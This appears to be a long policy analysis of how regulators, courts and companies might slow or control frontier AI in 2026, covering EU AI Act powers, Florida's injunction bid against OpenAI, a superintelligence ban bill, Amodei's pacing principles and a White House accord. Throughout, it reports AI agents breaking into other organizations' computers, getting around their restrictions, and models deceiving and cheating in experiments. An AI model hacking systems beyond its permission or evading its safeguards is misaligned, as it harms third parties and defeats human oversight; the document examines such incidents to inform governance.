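The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received them, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. By September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

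After their agents broke into other organizations' computers over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

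*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. As far as was publicly known, it had used Article 91 but had not ordered a recall or imposed a fine.

### How far the law reaches

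The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, even if they trained it abroad. But the Commission can remove a model only from that market. Losing its European customers would give the Californian company a strong reason to fix the problem, but the company could keep selling the model in the United States, and an American customer's agent could still attack a Spanish power grid.

The EU has a much harder time acting against models that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption covered the summer's incidents because they happened during tests. But Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

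The Act's text offers some support to each side. Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks that come from a model's development, and the Act's introduction says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. But the same passage excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than for the company's unreleased research model.

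Even if the Commission won that argument, it could not withdraw a model that nobody sells. To halt a training run, it would have to evaluate the model and then treat the halt as a way of reducing the risk. The Commission has not tried this, so no court has ruled on it. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. They are probably adequate for agents that a company sells, but they would cover the laboratories where the summer's incidents began only if the Commission won the dispute over research.

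Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from withdrawal. The Act excuses openly published models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. However, Article 93 is addressed to the developer, so a recall would not bind others who hold a copy.

The procedure could be fast, but the Commission hasn't shown that it can be. Four months after gaining its powers, it was still reading the companies' answers. At the rate METR measured, AI models' time horizons would have more than doubled in that time. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the July amendments, lawmakers called on the Commission to give the AI Office enough people and money to work "within reasonable timeframes".

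Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. In November, several advocacy groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, to fine companies and remove models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies report about their compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies reporting honestly.

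### The burden on European companies

Many European businesses think the Act's requirements are already too demanding. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on its main obligations. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would put Europe at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

*EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Virkkunen opposed a delay that September and promised to apply the rules in an innovation-friendly way. She had warned that postponing the rules could leave businesses less certain about the law. A year later she was arguing that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). By then, the July amendments had given companies part of what they wanted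 by postponing the high-risk rules. The amendments also acknowledged that complying had been a heavier burden than expected.

The complaint is more convincing about those rules, which affect ordinary businesses that make or use AI products, than about the rules on systemic risk, because few European companies train models with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's power over models would affect most European companies as customers. If the Commission withdrew an American model, European companies that had built products on it would lose access while their competitors elsewhere kept it. Cornelißen advises them to rehearse switching to another developer's model.

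## Florida's request that a court stop OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has tried to halt AI development without a law like the EU's, using statutes and legal claims meant for misleading advertisements and dangerous products. On September 28, 2026, he asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The privacy group EPIC had explained in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* why such a case was possible: "No law has an AI exemption."

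### From a chatbot lawsuit to a halt

Uthmeier had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. No state had done so before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence and harm children. Its ten counts rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on much older types of claim, such as negligence, defective design and public nuisance (conduct that endangers a community's health or safety).

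OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because the complaint cited a federal statute on children's privacy. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that on July 10 Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court and accused the company of stalling. Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10 that the state had won.

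The September motion went well beyond the original lawsuit. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists the orders that Uthmeier wanted:

| Order requested in September | Did the June complaint ask for it? |
|---|---|
| No new AI models without independent safeguards | No, though it alleged that OpenAI had tested ChatGPT's safety inadequately |
| No use of ChatGPT by minors in Florida | Not explicitly, though it alleged that ChatGPT was dangerous for children |
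| No collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Yes |
| No misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy | Largely; it asked for an end to misrepresentations about ChatGPT's risks |
| Limits on ChatGPT's human-like manner, including first-person language, and on prolonging conversations | Not explicitly, though it alleged that these features were deceptive or harmful |

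The motion would make new development conditional on "third-party approved safety guardrails", a phrase quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Unlike the June order against Anthropic, this pause would include a condition for restarting. The phrase alone does not specify who the third party would be or what standard it would apply. If OpenAI could choose its own evaluator, the condition might be easy to meet.

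### The evidence and OpenAI's answer

Uthmeier cited the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health site. The motion also relied on an Axios report, published two days earlier, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

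One of the state's arguments used OpenAI's own calls for regulation. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," its lawyers wrote, referring to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that companies' own work on safety came first and that OpenAI wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This position is consistent, because a company can support limits on the whole industry without agreeing to be the only one that slows down, and it does not admit to breaking existing rules by asking for new ones. Still, OpenAI's statements make it harder for the company to dismiss the danger as imaginary.

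By early December, no hearing or ruling on the motion had been publicly reported. In mid-November, the technology policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as "under deliberation", with no event after the September filing (*Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026).

### What a judge has to find

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys one can face fines or jail for contempt of court. A temporary injunction, which federal courts call a preliminary one, applies while the case continues. Judges are cautious about granting these because they have to decide before hearing all the evidence. A Vermont judge, in an order about a man's attempt to block software updates, called injunctions an extraordinary remedy that courts do not grant routinely.

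To issue a temporary injunction, Florida courts generally require a substantial likelihood of winning the case, irreparable harm without the order, no adequate remedy in money, and a benefit to the public interest. Each is harder to show for a possible future catastrophe than for an injury that has already occurred.

Uthmeier must show that OpenAI is probably breaking Florida law, which is hard to do for models that do not exist yet. The trade practices act defines "trade or commerce" as advertising, offering, providing or distributing something. Selling ChatGPT to Floridians clearly qualifies, but training an unreleased model in another state may not. Public nuisance law is a better fit because courts can use it to remove a continuing danger, but the state would still need to connect break-ins at Hugging Face and in Australia to a threat to people in Florida. The judge could find the claims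 about children convincing and still refuse to stop development.

OpenAI has also denied responsibility for what people do with its chatbot. In a separate lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A catastrophe caused by an AI agent acting on its own would weaken that defense, since there might be no human criminal to blame.

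Mass deaths would be irreparable harm, so the dispute would be about how likely they are and how soon they could happen. In a 2008 case over limits on Navy sonar training that might injure whales, the US Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction requires irreparable harm to be likely, not merely possible. Under that standard, a 1 percent chance of killing a million people might not be enough, even though it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths.

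Some judges have weighed the size of a harm against its probability. In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed granting a preliminary injunction when

P × (harm to the plaintiff without the order) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant with it)

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Suppose Florida has a 20 percent chance of winning, and a halt until the trial would cost OpenAI $2 billion. The order would be justified if it prevented more than $8 billion in expected harm. Preventing a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would be worth $10 billion, which is enough.

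Posner's formula suits rare disasters much better than a requirement that harm be likely, but it depends on a probability that experts cannot agree on. Florida courts also use a different test, under which a judge who gave the state only a 20 percent chance of winning would have to refuse its request, however bad the potential catastrophe.

Florida has one advantage over a private plaintiff, because the state's appeals courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce laws protecting the public. That could spare Uthmeier from proving when a disaster would occur, but he would still have to show a probable violation of the law.

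**No adequate remedy in money.** The state can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, or up to $10 billion for a million violations. That might deter false advertising, but it would not substitute for preventing a catastrophe, which could kill the people entitled to compensation and bankrupt the company that owed it. For a harm on that scale, this is the easiest of the four requirements to meet.

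**The public interest.** Stopping new development would do the public little immediate harm, because customers would keep the existing models. But a long halt could delay useful medicines or better defenses against hackers. The order would also bind only OpenAI and Altman, so the danger might move to a competitor. Still, a judge could reasonably give weight to the fact that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had himself supported slowing down.

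When Uthmeier filed the motion, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, so it could argue that there was no immediate danger for the court to prevent. It resumed training three days later. A court order would have prevented OpenAI from deciding alone when it was safe to resume.

### Constitutional and administrative limits

Any halt in the United States, whether by a court or an agency, also has to comply with the Constitution. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the lawsuits that AI companies might bring if the government required its approval for models, much as the FAA certifies aircraft, or if it classified AI research as secret.

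The First Amendment limits government restrictions on speech. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people create with the model, but not the weights. One of their main examples is *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. The government required an export license to share the program, and its author argued that this stopped him from teaching and publishing his work. A federal court ruled that software could be speech. On appeal, judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and the case ended without a binding precedent.

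Weights are closer to the second kind of code, because people can't express ideas to each other through billions of numbers that none of them can interpret. A ban on training would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research. Mark and Scher call secrecy rules for research a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the rules stop speech before it happens. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

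Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing models may therefore face a weaker free-speech objection than its request to change how ChatGPT responds. Calling something a public nuisance doesn't avoid that objection. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let officials shut down a scandalous newspaper as a nuisance.

The proposed ban on minors could also face legal obstacles. In August 2025 a federal judge refused Uthmeier's request for an injunction against Snapchat, finding that Florida's law restricting children's social media accounts was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). An appeals court later allowed Florida to enforce the law while litigation continued. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in another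 lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, the widow of a man killed there argues that free speech cannot shield OpenAI.

Administrative law is a greater obstacle for federal agencies. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before making decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system would require a new law from Congress, and warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Uthmeier avoids this problem because the trade practices act already lets the attorney general ask for injunctions. But a judge might doubt that Florida's legislature meant a consumer law to cover training AI models.

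Due process requires the government to treat people fairly before taking away something they are entitled to. Mark and Scher consider this a minor risk for an approval system, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when. If a permit gave a company a right to train, the company could demand notice and a hearing before losing it. They also think equal protection, which limits unjustified differences in treatment, is unlikely to be a serious barrier. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is therefore stronger as a policy argument than as a constitutional one.

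### When a court blocked a halt

Companies can also use injunctions to end a government's halt. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose boats supplied the rigs, and other companies sued to lift the moratorium.

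On June 22, while oil was still pouring into the Gulf, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. Federal law allowed the department to suspend drilling that threatened serious harm, but it had to give a reasoned explanation, or its decision would be "arbitrary and capricious". Feldman found that the department had not explained why one rig's failure showed an immediate danger on all the others. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. He also found that the department had not explained why it chose 500 feet, and that its safety report had wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium.

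After the Louisville crash, the FAA had a good answer to that question because other MD-11s shared the suspect design. An agency that stopped every frontier model after one escaped could point out that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had got around their restrictions, but it would still have to show that other companies' models or safeguards had the same weakness.

An appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling. On July 12 Salazar issued a second moratorium, which he explained more fully and based on the type of drilling equipment rather than depth. He lifted it on October 12, seven weeks early, after the department had introduced new safety rules. Feldman later held the department in contempt for imposing the second moratorium, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2012.

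The department could correct its case because it already had the legal power to suspend drilling. An agency trying to halt AI could lose because it lacked both evidence and legal authority, and only Congress could grant that authority. The department still took 20 days to correct its case, and a dangerous training run might finish in that time.

### What courts can contribute

A court case is much more open than the letter that took Anthropic's models offline. Florida published its accusations, and OpenAI can contest them. A judge who grants an injunction must give reasons, which a higher court can review. Other states can bring their own cases without waiting for Congress. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) has already subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the subpoena could produce evidence the company would not otherwise disclose.

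How quickly a court acts depends on the judge. Courts can issue emergency orders within hours, but Uthmeier did not ask for one, and more than two months passed after the motion without a reported ruling. If a judge refuses a temporary order, the underlying dispute can remain unresolved for much longer. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* rejected Elon Musk's attempt to block several of OpenAI's business activities. The judge offered an early trial on part of the case, but witnesses were still testifying in May 2026.

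A Florida court also has limited reach. It can punish OpenAI for disobeying an order, but OpenAI could argue that one state has no right to control research elsewhere. The order would not bind companies outside the lawsuit. Suing several developers together could reduce that problem, though each would bring its own evidence and defenses. Nonprofit groups have accused Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of knowingly building catastrophically dangerous technology, according to a headline carried with CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*.

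Courts work best when the threatened harm resembles one that has already occurred. A judge could stop a company from repeating a test that let agents break into other people's computers, without deciding whether AI might someday kill millions. The broader halt Uthmeier requested would be easier to obtain if OpenAI accepted his invitation. The two sides could then propose a consent order, which a judge can approve without a full trial and enforce if the company later stops complying.

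## A ban, a speed limit or a voluntary accord

By the fall of 2026, American politicians and AI executives were arguing about whether the whole industry should keep building more capable AI, and how fast. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a legal speed limit. President Trump preferred a voluntary accord, which six companies signed.

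### What AI workers asked for in July

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2. They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers, and included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

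Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments have to lay this groundwork early, or they may have to rely on much worse methods. The hurried June order against Anthropic is a fair example of such a method.

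Employees of such powerful companies needed the government's help because their employers are rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing, because it can win the market if its rival slows down and avoid falling behind if its rival races. Both therefore race and end up with the result they liked less. A promise to slow down doesn't solve this unless each company can check that the other is keeping it. Competition law may also prevent them from making such a promise, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

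### Banning superintelligence

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on September 23. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The second criterion makes this definition broader than the usual one, because an AI system that could design a deadly enough virus might qualify even if it were worse than people at most other work.

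The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Evaluators can already test for these abilities, though not for superintelligence itself. But some models already on sale may have them. Several developers have been unable to rule out that their models would help with biological weapons, and researchers have repeatedly caught models deceiving people in experiments. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so somebody would have to decide how much of each ability to allow.

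Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to send the department their plans before developing a model and get its final approval before releasing the model to the public. A board would give the department scientific and technical advice.

Unlike the June order against Anthropic, this pause has a condition for ending, but meeting that condition could take years. NIH needed sixteen months to turn the Asilomar principles into rules, even with a committee already at work, and the new department would first have to hire people.

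The department would enforce its rules mainly by refusing approval. Roll Call mentions no penalties for a company that trained a forbidden model anyway. Without penalties, the department would have to rely on companies' fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, which is a weak deterrent when a model could earn billions of dollars. The department could reject dangerous plans before development began, but requiring approval only before public release would leave internal use uncovered.

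Sanders's main argument is that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control of their products, it is irresponsible to let them make those products more powerful. Casar added that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". An airline, for example, can't decide for itself how many crashes are acceptable.

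The strongest objection to an American pause is that other countries would keep developing AI. Amodei has estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A longer pause could let Chinese companies take the lead, and superintelligence might then come from a developer that American regulators can't reach. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement, but the pause could begin before one was reached.

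The best reply comes from Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Under this plan, a pause of a few months would use up only part of the American lead. Sanders and Casar's pause could outlast the lead, because it would end when the rules were ready, regardless of how the talks were going.

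A ban would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Casar also expects medical breakthroughs from AI. Companies could keep selling many existing systems during the pause, but if Amodei is even partly right, a delay of several years would mean the deaths of many people whom better AI could have saved. Supporters of a ban have to argue that the risk of catastrophe is large enough to justify that.

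Even some AI safety campaigners had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but called for "a more measured approach".

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". In June, however, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, so the company evidently thought a pause could become possible.

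Amodei's own proposal grew stronger over the year. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, as the FAA requires for aircraft, and a government power to block their release. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been helping to build its successors since roughly the summer, and progress had sped up drastically. The Hugging Face break-in had also shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

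Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when researchers had only weak models to study. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn why they do this and how to prevent it. This is a good argument for slowing down now, but if more capable models always make better research subjects, a company can always justify building another one before it slows down.

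The September essay also proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside an AI company with almost the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. With them there, the company could not quietly abandon a slowdown. By contrast, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had only six days at OpenAI.

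Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. These supervisors represent an authority that can punish the bank, whereas a private evaluator would need a law to back it up. Even supervisors with legal powers can be too timid. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve admitted its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

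On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describe what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a frontier model's risks whenever it began training the model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
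2. **Testing and auditing.** The government, or organizations it licensed, would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
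5. **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model past certain levels of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The second principle would fill a gap in most of the year's other proposals. Lieu's emergency shutdown bill mainly concerns models that are already running, and the EU would struggle to act against a model that nobody sells. Amodei's law would let officials stop a training run before the model existed. He wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had experienced something close to such a call in June.

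Amodei's plan resembles the Sanders and Casar bill more than his rejection of a pause suggests. Both would let officials keep a dangerous model from the public, and the fifth principle could become an indefinite halt if safety never caught up. The main difference is that the bill would stop development until the department had written its rules, while Amodei's plan would let development continue until officials found a reason to block it.

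### What a waiting period would do

The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement directly. If each model speeds up the research that produces the next one, new models could arrive faster and faster.

Suppose a company has just trained a model that needs 96 days of research to produce a successor, and each new model does research twice as fast as the one before. The next five successors would take 48, 24, 12, 6 and 3 days, so the company would get through six generations in 189 days. Now suppose it must wait W days before it can use each new model for this research. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, the total would be

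189 + 6 × W days.

But work would not stop, because Amodei's wait applies only to the newest model. The company could keep using older models, which are slower but not useless. Allowing for that makes a big difference:

| Wait | Six generations if work stops during each wait | Six generations if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 189 days | 189 days |
| 14 days | 273 days | 227 days |
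| 60 days | 549 days | 321 days |
| 90 days | 729 days | 374 days |

If older models kept doing research during the wait, a 90-day wait would delay the sixth model by about six months and a 14-day wait by just over five weeks, but neither would stop the acceleration. With a 60-day wait, the first model's research would produce the third model 12 days before the company could use the second, and the last two models would arrive 24 and 15 days after their predecessors. Real training runs take weeks however fast the research goes, so the last few generations would take longer than this. But a law meant to prevent runaway self-improvement should also limit how soon a company can train the next model, which the fifth principle could do.

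A wait would still give people time to find problems before a model could pass them on to its successor, but two weeks may not be enough. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in late May, and the company did not connect them to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, more than seven weeks later. A 60-day wait would have covered that period.

The wait would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Companies and regulators could also disagree about which research counts as improving a model's abilities. For instance, a better way of finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators could catch the most obvious abuses.

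### What Anthropic already does

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work. It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers to block misuse.

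According to Parekh, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Embedded evaluators have begun work at the company. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead.

Olle Häggström (2026), who wants AI development to stop, says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

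Lifland makes a related criticism of Amodei, who writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little about international agreements. Lifland thinks researchers would need many years to learn how to align a superintelligent system reliably, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, an American law could help, but it could not provide enough time without a deal that binds other countries.

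### Is it regulatory capture?

The Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting tests that only established companies can afford.

The suspicion is reasonable. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leading companies keep their lead. Amodei also wants stronger controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day he published the second essay. This is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have expected the plan to ruin the company.

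Other parts of the plan don't look designed to protect Anthropic. Small companies would be exempt until they approached the frontier. The wait would most hurt the company with the best model, which would have the most to gain from using that model in research. Amodei also wants to give clearer blocking powers to a government that has already taken two of Anthropic's models offline.

A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still be a good rule. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason for Congress to be careful about the details. For instance, a company should not choose its own evaluators or write the test its competitors have to pass. His interest is a weaker reason to reject the basic idea that someone outside a company should be able to stop a dangerous training run. Sanders and Casar, who have no AI company to protect, also want outside approval.

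### The White House accord

Trump's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six executives signed on September 29, 2026, and which did not need a vote in Congress. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

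The accord's title is misleading because, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump also signed an order that day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use. The accord therefore concerns the models that companies are building now, as well as the hypothetical systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to have four layers of control:

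- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

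The structure is sensible because a warning that a manager ignores can still reach someone with the power to act on it. Banks use a similar arrangement, in which one group manages a risk, another checks the first, and auditors report to the board.

Supporters can also point out that six companies that had disagreed publicly about safety accepted the same list on one day, while Congress was blocking or postponing its own bills. The companies agreed to keep meeting to develop common standards. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might face a consumer-protection lawsuit like Florida's. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

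The accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and puts nobody in charge of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers defines a danger that would require a company to stop training. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation.

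OpenAI's experience shows that such a structure can guarantee little. Its safety rules already gave a board committee oversight of decisions about dangerous models, yet its staff let the hacking test continue in June and restarted it too soon in July. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents broke into other organizations' computers. An outside auditor might have pressed the executives harder, but under the accord they could have ignored the auditor too.

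The accord also leaves the prisoner's dilemma unsolved. If one company cuts back its audits to save time, the others can complain but can't force it to restore them. Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start". Two months later he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

The signatories accepted that turning their commitments into law might eventually make sense. Stanton reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and that Senate Democrats plan to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Overriding a veto takes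 a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

Lawmakers might find it easier to start by making the accord's audits compulsory and giving regulators the results. The companies have already accepted the audits in principle, and regulators would need the results to enforce either a speed limit or a ban.

### Preparing society instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on how fast models improve. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that people and organizations will adapt much more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected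 defense against AI's risks.

Resilience means preparing to withstand harm that nobody managed to prevent. Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early use of Mythos, was one example. Other measures could include backup controls for power grids and faster detection of new diseases. These would help against models from any country, including models whose weights anyone can download. A ban or speed limit that covered only American developers would not stop models built elsewhere.

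The argument about slow adaptation is more convincing for ordinary businesses than for criminals. A hospital may need years to change how it works around a new AI system, while a hacker can start using a better model the day it comes out. Models may also improve faster than defenders can prepare. At METR's measured rate, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in the two years it might take to replace a utility's old control systems. A speed limit would give defenders more time for such upgrades, so it complements efforts to build resilience.

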